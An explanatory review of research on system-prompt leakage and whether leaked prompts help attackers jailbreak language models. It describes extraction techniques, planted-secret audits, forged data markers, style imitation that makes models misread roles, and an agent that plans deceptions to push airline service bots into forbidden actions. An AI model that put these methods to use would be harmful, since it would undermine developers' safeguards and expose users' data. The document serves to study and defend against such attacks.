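# System-prompt leakage as a step towards jailbreaking a language model

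## System prompts, safeguards and what leakage means

A system prompt is the text a developer uses to instruct a language model before a conversation begins. For example, a company that wants a customer-service assistant usually rents a model instead of training one, writes a page or more of instructions, and has its software place them before whatever the customer types. Customers normally don't see these instructions, but they can often get the model to disclose them, word for word or in substance. Security researchers call this system-prompt leakage.

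Leakage matters to a developer who regards the prompt as a trade secret. Whether it also matters for safety is a harder question. Many writers think that someone who has read the instructions will find it easier to get the model to do what its safety rules forbid. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the system prompt contains and how much the product relies on it for protection.

### What the prompt contains and how it reaches the model

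Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The system prompt begins with the model's role, which is to act as the chain's assistant and answer questions about opening hours, orders and medicines sold without a prescription. Under the rules that follow, the chatbot should give no dose except the one printed on the package and should never discuss one customer's order with another. The prompt also includes refusal wording, a polite sentence that sends the customer to a pharmacist when a question falls outside the rules. The tool descriptions at the end cover two functions the model can call, one to look up an order and one to request a repeat prescription, and list the details each function needs.

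Real system prompts look much like this, and some contain more. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), mentions that developers may include business logic and even passwords.

A language model reads and continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts all text. The system prompt goes into the same sequence as the customer's message, not through a separate channel, and only labels distinguish the two. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the "chat is still just a sequence of tokens". An older version of that page, *Templates for Chat Models*, states that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles".

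The labels are a convention that each model learns in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models, built from the same base model, that expect different markers around a user's message. It warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The default format for BlenderBot, an early chatbot, has no role labels, only spaces between the turns.

OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models describes five roles. Each message opens with a special token and a short header that gives its role, and further tokens mark where the content starts and stops. The "developer" message contains what most people call the system prompt, along with descriptions of the developer's tools, written as function definitions with plain-language comments. The "system" message contains the model's identity, the date and the built-in tools. The model reads all of this as text,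 so it can in principle repeat any of it.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output or actions. The pharmacy has four kinds, which act at different points as a message passes through the product.

Before the model receives the message, an external filter may check it for signs that the writer wants to, for example, misuse a medicine. The filter is a separate program or a second model, and it can reject the message before the chatbot processes it. A message that passes joins the system prompt in the token sequence, and the model starts to compute a reply. Two safeguards act at this stage. One is the prompt rule, such as the instruction to give no dose except the printed one. It works only because the model reads it and tends to follow it, and the pharmacy can change it by editing a line. The other is the trained refusal, a tendency to decline certain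 requests, such as those for help in making a poison. The model's maker instilled this tendency in training, so it is present in every product built on the model and does not depend on the system prompt.

The finished reply can also go through an external filter. The fourth safeguard, the tool permission, applies when the model calls a tool instead of answering. The pharmacy's order database checks who has logged in and returns only that customer's orders. The prescription service rejects any request without a valid prescription. Even if a customer persuaded the chatbot to request a neighbour's order, the database would return nothing.

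The pharmacy protects its customers' orders with both an instruction in the prompt and a check in the database. Prompt rules and trained refusals both depend on how the same model responds, so one clever message may get past both. Filters and permissions run as separate software, although a filter that is itself a language model has much the same weaknesses as the model it guards.

### Leakage, jailbreak and prompt injection

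System-prompt leakage is an outcome in which someone learns developer instructions they were not meant to see. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if they plant it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads. The injected instructions can be harmless, as when a student gets the pharmacy chatbot to write an essay on Napoleon.

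Papers disagree on how prompt injection, jailbreaking and system-prompt leakage relate. Wallace and colleagues list them as separate attacks. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) counts jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection and leakage as one of its possible results. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts threats by the part of the input concerned, with leakage as the main threat to system prompts and jailbreaks as the main threat from user prompts. The disagreement is mostly about classification, but it makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

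If the pharmacy chatbot recites its whole system prompt to anyone who asks but declines every request for dangerous information, it has leaked its prompt without being jailbroken. If the developer never told it to keep the prompt private, there has been no injection either, because the chatbot broke no instruction. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested leakage in 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models behind one interface. They planted a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and instructed the model to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, got the code out of 296 of them. Each success shows that a model put a user's request above its system instruction at least once but, as the researchers note, not that the model is open to harmful-content jailbreaks.

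A user who persuades the chatbot to explain how to forge a prescription, without ever seeing a line of its instructions, has jailbroken it without leakage. This may not be an injection either, at least on the narrower definition. Wallace and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation, because they target behaviour the model learned in training.

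Partial leaks are harder to classify. When the chatbot refuses to discuss a neighbour's order, the customer learns one of its rules, so the refusal reveals part of the prompt even when the safeguard works. Wallace and colleagues deliberately accept some of this, since they wanted a model to refuse to recite its prompt but to answer ordinary questions about it, such as whether the model has a web browser. Xia and colleagues separate "formal stealing", where the attacker obtains the prompt token by token, from "function stealing", where the attacker obtains a substitute that makes the model behave in the same way. The substitute may be enough for a competitor who wants to copy the product, but it is less clear whether it would help someone who wants to get past one particular rule. A model may also respond to a request for its prompt by inventing a convincing one, which is not a leak.

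### The instruction hierarchy

Developers want a model to follow their instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. The instruction hierarchy, a rule that models learn in training, is meant to ensure this. It ranks system instructions above user requests, and user requests above text from tools and documents. Wallace and colleagues proposed it after arguing that models often gave text from all these sources the same priority. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges.

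Under this rule, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not become a gardening assistant. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a composite request into pieces (write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines), placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained.

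*The Instruction Hierarchy* describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to give system messages priority over user messages, and compares it with a version trained without the hierarchy data. By the paper's measure, defence against prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the hierarchy training contained no jailbreaks, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. That interpretation is open to doubt because the jailbreak tests put the hostile text in the system message, the top rank, where a model that merely obeyed the ranking should have followed it. A more general wariness probably explains part of the improvement, as the trained model also refused more harmless messages that resembled attacks. Explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt of a model without this training gave much weaker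 protection.

Model providers have since made such training routine. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary chat data also push models towards obeying the system prompt, even when nobody intends it, because the replies in those data nearly always do so. OpenAI's guide ranks five roles, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes its own five-level scheme, found no earlier published training recipe with more than three or four levels.

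Training makes some continuations more likely than others, but it does not enforce a separation between the developer's tokens and the user's. A message unlike anything in the training examples may still lead the model to disregard the developer's instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a training objective and "not an architectural guarantee". The role labels may also have less influence than the message formats suggest. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage. They found that the passage's style could outweigh its label. Wallace and colleagues had already written that their own models were likely still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

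### Early disclosures and the claim built on them

The problem is about as old as public access to models that follow instructions. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user's message could make GPT-3 stop following its earlier instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison later named the weakness prompt injection. The blogger Shawn Wang then used it to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* recounts these episodes as background to the better-known Bing hack.

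In February 2023, within days of the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to recite what appeared to be its rules, and posted screenshots. Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023) describes the exchange. The chatbot gave its code name, "Sydney", and then said it could not disclose the name. Its rules covered tone and accuracy, and one barred it from writing jokes or poems for influential politicians. Willison (2023) published an extract that includes a rule making the rules "confidential and permanent", which the chatbot broke by reciting them.

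Business Insider could not reproduce the exchange, and The Decoder warned that the model might have made the text up. Microsoft then removed most of the doubt. Fortune (2023) quotes a statement from its spokesperson explaining that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and BGR, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had confirmed the rules as real. This did not establish whether Liu had obtained them complete and word for word.

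Liu went on to extract further internal details, such as possible output formats. But neither Business Insider nor The Decoder describes anyone using the recited rules to make Bing break its content restrictions, and the safety argument depends on this step. The argument requires that an attacker can recover the system prompt accurately enough to use it, and that knowing the prompt makes a later attack more successful than the same attacker could have managed without it.

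Many authors assert the second link. Wallace and colleagues say that knowing the prompt can aid other attacks, and Xia and colleagues say that leakage enables more targeted ones. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely cited list of security risks, includes the two-step sequence as an attack scenario. These claims describe what one would expect and are not backed by measurements.

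A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *r* be the probability that an attacker recovers the prompt. Let *s*₁ be the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, under a stated criterion) with the prompt known, and *s*₀ the rate with it unknown. If a failed attempt at recovery costs the attacker nothing, going for the prompt first adds

*r* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

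to the chance of success. Suppose that recovery works 80% of the time and that knowledge of the prompt lifts the success rate from 10% to 15%. The detour is then worth four percentage points. If knowledge of the prompt makes no difference to the later attack, the detour is worth nothing, even against a model that leaks every time.

A model that prioritizes instructions poorly will tend both to leak its system prompt and to succumb to jailbreaks. The leak may be only a symptom of a weakness that the attacker could have exploited anyway, so finding models that do both doesn't show that leaks help attackers jailbreak them.

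## How system prompts are recovered, and how accurately

To exploit a system prompt, an attacker has to obtain it and judge whether the text is genuine. Judging this is difficult because a language model can write a convincing set of instructions even when it has none to disclose, and an outsider can rarely compare the result with the original.

### Routes to the prompt

Most research studies attackers who can only chat with the model. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) found that five simple handwritten requests were enough to extract most of the prompts in their development set from the models of the time. They then had GPT-4 rephrase the five into 100 more. Running all 105 against one system prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar, and a scoring step picked the reply most likely to be the true prompt.

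Later techniques are more varied. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into structural techniques, which use formats or framings that the model never learned to refuse, and persuasive techniques, which exploit conflicts between being helpful and following its restrictions. Either kind can take one message or a whole conversation.

Developers often instruct the model to keep its prompt secret, and the model often discloses it anyway. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the reason inside three small open models. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, and computed the ratio

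*A*<sub>def</sub> / (*A*<sub>def</sub> + *A*<sub>adv</sub>),

where *A*<sub>def</sub> is the average attention on the secrecy instruction and *A*<sub>adv</sub> the average attention on the attacker's message. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was there from the first token of the reply. In the raw scores the attacker's message had only a slight advantage, but the softmax, an exponential function that turns those scores into weights, magnified it. This is an association, found in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Low attention to the secrecy instruction may accompany a leak without causing it.

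Tool calls are a second route. A model that can write files or send messages may put its instructions in a file or message, even if it would not recite them in the chat. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues obtained three of their planted codes this way, and coding agents have also disclosed their prompts.

Some system prompts leak through the application, without the model having to output them. Open WebUI is an open-source web interface for language models, in which an administrator sets the system prompts and ordinary users chat. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that the application sent those prompts, along with the list of available models, to any ordinary user who logged in. The entry dates from 13 July 2026 and covers every version before 0.8.9, which fixed the flaw. According to the entry, the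 prompts give attackers inside knowledge that helps them bypass restrictions. The severity score of 6.5 out of 10 (medium) reflects only a high loss of confidentiality, with no effect on the system's integrity or availability.

A prompt may also ship with software that runs on the user's computer. Zheng and colleagues compared some of their results with prompts that a group called Piebald AI had obtained by unpacking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can look up their prompts. xAI published the system prompts of its Grok models on GitHub. An attacker may also find that others have already collected the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to GitHub collections, with over 137,000 stars, that hold prompts from more than 30 AI products, including Cursor, Devin and Replit.

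System prompts obtained through software flaws, unpacked programs or official releases are the developer's own text, although the developer may have changed it since. When a prompt is extracted through conversation or tool calls, the model generates the text, which may be a copy, a summary or made up.

### Leaks from deployed applications

Yang and colleagues carried out the largest measurement of the three 2026 studies on this question. They chose 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sampled for popularity, function and category. They took their requests from public security communities and sent each one ten times, since a model's replies vary. Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms. The researchers anonymised the platforms, so the figures can't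 be used to rank them. In an earlier and larger study of a single platform, cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, the assistants that users build on ChatGPT, were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had an instruction against disclosure. This shows that such instructions often fail, but not how much they help, because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

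The leaked prompts differed a good deal in how sensitive they were:

| Content of the leaked prompts | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task specifications and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow information, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
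| Rules for defending the model against jailbreaks and injection | 0.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to jailbreaking. It covers eight or nine applications, most of them on one platform. Yang and colleagues argue that such rules reveal when a model refuses, which would let an attacker tailor attempts to avoid the refusal. They did not test whether this works.

The 0.8% figure also counts only proprietary rules for protecting the underlying model. It apparently leaves out the secrecy instructions that half of the leaking prompts contained. A restriction like the pharmacy chatbot's rule on doses would presumably count as an operating rule, and operating rules leaked every time. So prompts with a worked-out defence against jailbreaks seem to be rare, but an attacker can often find out what a particular product will not do.

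The researchers did not have the original prompts, so they asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. For the other leaks, they required replies with the same meaning in at least seven of ten repetitions of a request, and two researchers then independently confirmed the leak from the logs. They contacted 368 developers, so most of the 1,064 leaks were probably confirmed the second way.

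A model that invents the same text every time would pass the repetition test, but this risk seems modest in this study. Applications on these platforms normally have a system prompt, and a model could not have made up some of the recovered text. For example, one travel planner's prompt contained a working key for a map service, which the developer cancelled after hearing from the researchers. It is less clear how complete the leaks were, because the headline figure counts applications that disclosed prompt content without measuring how much each one disclosed.

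### Planted secrets

A researcher who writes the system prompt can check with certainty whether recovered text is correct. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues could do this in their NEVAN audit because they had planted the 16-character codes themselves. A model can't produce the right code by luck, since there are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities, and a program can check for it without anyone judging whether a reply looks authentic.

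Of the 67 models that did not reveal their code, 17 could not be reached with text prompts and 50 responded without revealing it. The AI agent therefore succeeded with 296 of the 346 models it could test, or about 86%.

Many of the 50 models that held out are recent ones from the largest companies, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Slightly older relatives, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, disclosed the code. GPT-5 is one exception to this trend, since it held out but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Near the end of the campaign, a researcher guided the agent in attacking the most resistant models, but about 2,700 conversations produced only one more success. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that held out has withstood only the techniques they tried. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea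 that every system prompt can be easily extracted. Extraction from the newest models now seems to take more effort, or different techniques, than it did for models released a few months earlier.

The method gets its certainty from an artificial test, in which the system prompt was a few sentences long and the code had no meaning. A real prompt may run to several pages, and a model that outputs one string might still summarise a long prompt badly. The scoring can also undercount leaks, because it ignores replies that paraphrase the prompt or disclose the code in encoded form. NEVAN shows how often a determined tester can extract a protected item from a prompt, not how often someone can reconstruct an unknown prompt.

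### Recovery by agreement

Zheng and colleagues, who also used OpenRouter, make the broadest claim of the three studies. They report recovering the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tested in January 2026. They gave an AI coding agent 28 techniques, 14 for single messages and 14 for longer conversations, and allowed it 20 attempts per model. The agent favoured techniques that had already worked on that model, but also gave extra weight to those it had seldom tried. According to the paper, 33 of the models disclosed their prompts after a single request to describe themselves, and the other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, took several turns.

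The claim rests on how the researchers decided that a recovery had succeeded. For most models they had no original, so they measured whether the replies agreed with each other. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared two replies *A* and *B* by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

sim(*A*, *B*) = (**e**<sub>*A*</sub> · **e**<sub>*B*</sub>) / (‖**e**<sub>*A*</sub>‖ ‖**e**<sub>*B*</sub>‖).

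Similarity is close to 1 when replies have nearly the same meaning. Self-consistency is the similarity between replies the agent obtained with the same technique, and cross-skill consistency is the similarity between replies it obtained with different techniques. The consistency score is the average of the two, and a score of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction.

The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold of 0.7. It falls to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% (19 models) at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after examining the distribution of scores. The lowest-scoring model reached 0.715, so the threshold does little to separate good recoveries from bad ones.

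The researchers' own quality ratings are more modest than their headline result. They rate the recoveries from 28 models (68%) as weak, 12 (29%) as strong and one (2%), from Grok, as verbatim. A strong recovery has a detailed structure with specific rules and priorities, while a weak one gives the model's basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest.

The researchers had the original prompts for a few systems, and the agent recovered these well. Its version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 with the text xAI had published, and included the tags that mark off the policy section. For one component of Claude Code, the similarity with the unpacked prompt was 0.94. Similarity was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, the two open-source coding tools. In a further test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, the agent reached similarities between 0.73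 and 0.81 on four models within three attempts.

These comparisons are good evidence that the agent can recover much of a prompt when one exists. The Grok result is slightly weaker evidence, because a model may also learn a published prompt from its training data. A larger problem is that the researchers knew there was a prompt to find in each of these cases, but did not know this for most of the 41 models.

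### A prompt or a self-description

Someone who calls a model through an interface like OpenRouter has the developer's role and can supply the system prompt, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did. The company that made the model may also add instructions, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether it had. If nobody supplied a prompt, the agent was asking about a text that did not exist. The model could still answer because it had learned regular habits in training, along with a way to describe them.

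A model that answers from its training rather than its system prompt would probably still give consistent answers. If it has learned to be helpful and to refuse requests for malware, it will describe itself in much the same way however the question is worded. Agreement between replies shows that they have a stable source, but that source may be either the system prompt or the training.

*Just Ask* gives a worked example in which two replies name the company that made the model, list helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as its principles, and mention that it declines harmful or illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a successful extraction with high confidence. But almost any commercial assistant could give both replies without a system prompt.

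Training seems to explain some of the results better than a hidden prompt does. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. A company is unlikely to credit a competitor with its model in a system prompt, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the technique. Its replies to different techniques had a similarity of 0.689, but averaging that score with its self-consistency gave 0.770, so it counted as a success. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles in one attempt while denying that it had a verbatim document to share. The conversation that produced the recovery from GPT-5.2-Codex ended with a template framed as fictional.

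Those models may still have had system prompts. A model with a system prompt can get its maker's name wrong, and the 12 strong recoveries contain specific rules that may well come from a real text. But the consistency score can't show whether any particular model had a system prompt.

Zheng and colleagues checked the consistency score in experiments where they knew the system prompt, and they report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the original. However, for their controlled test of four leading models, they built each prompt from the identity and guidelines that the same model had given in earlier extractions. A model that ignored this prompt and repeated its usual self-description would therefore still produce text resembling the original. If the correlation comes from these prompts, it has the same weakness. Prompts that contradict the model's training would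 make a better test, because a reply could not match both the prompt and what the model learned in training.

An even simpler control would be to run the agent against a self-hosted open-weight model, where the researcher controls the whole input and can be certain there is no system prompt. If the agent still reached 0.7, that threshold would be too low to distinguish an extracted prompt from the model's description of itself.

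A result from Yang and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. While testing their own defence, they let an attacker keep whichever replies were closest to the true prompt. Semantic similarity rose to about 0.67, but when they read the replies, they found mostly paraphrases and high-level restatements. They used a different embedding model, so the figure doesn't translate directly to the scale in *Just Ask*, but it shows that a reply can score fairly high on similarity and still lose most of the prompt's detail.

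Companies sometimes reject a supposed leak on these grounds. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that collects reports of security flaws and passes them to vendors, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. One report included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that these were "hallucinations of the large model" and that no actual information had leaked (CERT Coordination Center, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, 2025). The company classed the incident as a traditional jailbreak.

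DeepSeek had an obvious interest in giving this answer, and the note contains no independent confirmation. But the explanation is plausible, and an outsider would have struggled to disprove it. Microsoft, by contrast, confirmed the rules that the Bing chatbot had recited. In both cases the text looked credible, but the public had only the vendor's word on whether it was genuine.

If DeepSeek was right that the prompt was invented, the user got past the model's restrictions without obtaining its real system prompt. A screenshot tends to make a jailbreak and a leak look like the same thing. The jailbreak also can't have depended on DeepSeek's particular instructions, because almost the same wording worked on other companies' models.

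### Exact words or the substance of the rules

How much an error matters depends on what the attacker wants to do next. A password or an API key is useless with one character wrong, so the right measure for these is exact match. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports it alongside cosine similarity and Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared by two texts. The names of tools and their parameters may also have to be exact if the attacker wants the model to call them in a particular way.

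A rule doesn't have to be recovered as exactly to be useful to an attacker. Someone who wants to get round the pharmacy chatbot's rule on doses needs to know what the rule forbids and whether it has exceptions, and a paraphrase could provide both. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that permits detailed answers once the user has established an educational context. An attacker who learns of that condition can try to meet it without knowing the developer's wording. The exact wording might still help, because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its role label. An attacker who had the developer's text could perhaps imitate it more convincingly.

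Similarity scores are a poor guide to either use, because an embedding represents the general meaning of a text and the attacker is often interested in a single clause. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt allows fuller dosing advice to users who have logged in as pharmacists. A recovery that missed only that sentence would score very highly but be missing what the attacker needed, while a reply that contained only that sentence would score badly and might be enough.

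A related problem is that the weak recoveries in *Just Ask*, even if accurate, give an attacker little new information. They contain instructions to be honest and to decline illegal requests, which an attacker already knows nearly every commercial model has.

A self-description that the model learned in training could help an attacker if it were accurate and specific, because the attacker would learn something about the model's trained refusals. A developer can't protect that information by hiding the system prompt. Counting it as system-prompt leakage would wrongly attribute to the prompt help that came from training.

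Attackers can also tolerate more uncertainty than researchers can. If they suspect that a recovered rule is made up, they can test whether the chatbot's behaviour fits it. A wrong guess wastes a few messages, unless the product blocks or reports suspicious users.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker, and they suggest testing this on concrete tasks. Until someone does, the probability of recovery, *r* in the earlier arithmetic, depends on what the attacker is assumed to need. By Zheng and colleagues' grading, it is 100% for a generic description, about 32% for specific rules, and 2% for the exact text.

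## How a disclosed prompt can weaken other safeguards

Knowing the system prompt helps an attacker only if something in it makes a later attempt more likely to work. Papers and security guides suggest five ways it could do so. Rules and exceptions show which conditions permit an answer, filter criteria and refusal wording show what the product checks, and tool names and permissions show what the system can do. An attacker can also imitate the prompt's format and style or, with the whole prompt, build a copy of the product to practise on.

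Researchers have experimented with disclosed prompts on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, and on coding agents, but the evidence is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. An experiment with an airline's policy provides direct evidence on rules and exceptions, while research on how models tell speakers apart provides less direct evidence on imitation. Support for the other three mechanisms comes mostly from reasoning and a few incident reports.

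### Rules and exceptions

OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000, and warns that attackers could use this information to exceed the limits. However, the figures are of little use to an attacker unless the chatbot can approve transactions without the payment system checking the limits itself. The bank probably publishes the limits in its terms and conditions anyway.

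An exception is more useful to an attacker because it shows what to claim. Zheng and colleagues recovered a Claude Code security policy that allows help with authorised security testing and hacking contests but rules out destructive techniques. The model usually can't check whether a test is authorised, so a false claim may succeed. But disclosure helps only attackers who would not have thought of the claim themselves, and most people who want help with hacking probably would. The model may also refuse because of its training, even if the prompt permits the request.

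In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the rules helps a dishonest customer. They adapted 20 tasks from an existing benchmark in which one language model plays an airline's customer and another plays its service agent. In each task the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify.

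The attacking system, CRAFT, divides the customer's work among separate components that pick out the relevant policy passages, plan a deception, list the facts to withhold, and conduct the conversation. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the service agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it merely failed at the task. They ran each task four times, using GPT-4o for both the service agent and the customer's side of the conversation.

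| Version of the attacker | Success per run | Tasks with at least one success in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Without policy analysis | 55.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Without the deception planner | 46.6% | 12 of 20 |
| Without the planner or the list of facts to withhold | 50.0% | 14 of 20 |
| Plain customer, with no planning or policy knowledge | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |

The difference between 70.0% and 55.0% is the closest measure of the gain from disclosure, because both versions plan a deception but only one has the policy analysis. The gap between the full system and the plain customer is 27.5 points, but much of that comes from planning. Policy knowledge seems to help mainly as material for a plan, since the version with policy analysis but no deception planner did little better than the plain customer.

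Even the 15-point advantage is uncertain. With four attempts at each task, the advantage is two tasks out of 20. The results are also noisy, as the attacker did slightly better with both planning components removed than with only the deception planner removed. Nakash and colleagues supplied the full, correct policy, whereas an attacker who extracts a prompt may get a paraphrase that omits the important clause. They acknowledge this and leave partial knowledge of the policy to future work. GPT-4o is also much older than today's leading models.

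Success was far lower on 30 retail tasks, where the service agent had to authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive. Against GPT-4o, CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of runs and the plain customer in none. Against Qwen2.5 70B, the most vulnerable of the five models tested as agents, the figures were 31.7% and 18.3%. The rates may be lower because the authentication rule gave the attacker no exception to claim, whereas an airline customer could pretend to have bought insurance. This is a guess, since the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. If it is right, disclosure should matter more for rules with conditions that the model can't verify than for flat prohibitions.

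### Filter criteria and refusal wording

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user often can't tell which of the four kinds of safeguard was responsible. If the system prompt contains a fixed refusal sentence, an attacker who has read it can tell when a refusal came from the prompt. Without that knowledge, they might keep rewording a request that a database will reject in any form.

A prompt may also list what the product checks for. Zheng and colleagues tested their extraction method on five production assistants, including Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot command-line tool, and reported finding rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what content filters cover. They argue that an attacker could use these to plan a bypass, but did not measure whether such plans succeed.

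A disclosed prompt can help an attacker get past an external filter only if it describes the filter accurately. Developers often have no reason to describe the filter in the prompt, since it runs as separate software and the model needs no instructions about it. A description would also normally list the topics the filter covers, but not explain how it classifies borderline messages. A filter trained on examples may have no short list of criteria to disclose.

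OWASP's example of leaked filtering criteria is a rule in the prompt itself, which tells the model to answer any request for information about another user with the same apology. Leaking the prompt reveals the restricted subject and the apology, but a customer could learn as much from a single refusal. The apology also doesn't reliably show which safeguard caused the refusal, because a model can use the same words when it refuses for another reason.

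### Format and style

An attacker who has the system prompt can copy its headings, tags and tone, hoping that the model will mistake the attacker's message for the developer's and give it the same priority.

The role-confusion research by Ye and colleagues gives the general idea some support. To train their role classifiers, they placed passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifiers could learn only how the tags affected the model's internal activity, and not, for example, that users tend to ask questions.

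The researchers then applied the classifiers to 200 real conversations in each of four models. When user messages had their proper tags, the classifiers mostly assigned them to the user. After the researchers put the same messages inside tool tags, which should have marked them as outside data, the classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The tool role never got more than 20%. So the models inferred who was speaking largely from how the text sounded, even when the tags contradicted it.

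This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to use a command planted in a web page to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as a user's to 70% when it registered most strongly. In jailbreak tests, text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers had it reworded to remove the style and keep the argument. The rewording test is better evidence of cause because only the style changed.

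None of these experiments used a leaked system prompt, and another result makes it doubtful that the findings extend to leaked prompts. Models seem to recognise system text mainly by its position. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system tags later in the input had no effect. A user's message always comes after the system prompt, so even a perfect imitation of the developer's wording might not register as the developer's. Text in the style of a user or of the model's own reasoning did confuse the models, but an attacker can imitate those styles without the system prompt.

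A leaked prompt might still help an attacker in a narrower way. Some applications place retrieved documents between markers and instruct the model in the prompt to treat everything inside as data. An attacker who knew the markers could forge one in a document, so that the text after it seemed to lie outside. The application can prevent this by removing the markers from untrusted text. The classifiers also cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better.

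Accurate details can also make a forged message more believable. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test on a GPT-4o banking agent, using injected text written as if it came from the customer. The attack worked 12.69% of the time when the text referred only to "the user" and "the model", and 16.79% when it named both correctly. With a wrong name for either one, the rate was 11.1%. These differences are small, and two names give an attacker much less information than a system prompt would. But the results suggest that invented details may slightly weaken an attack, so the accuracy of a recovered prompt could matter here too.

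### Tool names and permissions

A prompt with tool descriptions shows what the product can do besides generate text. Yang and colleagues found workflow information in some leaked prompts, including the names of workflows and their input and output parameters. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that the public collections of leaked prompts also contain details of how products connect to their tools.

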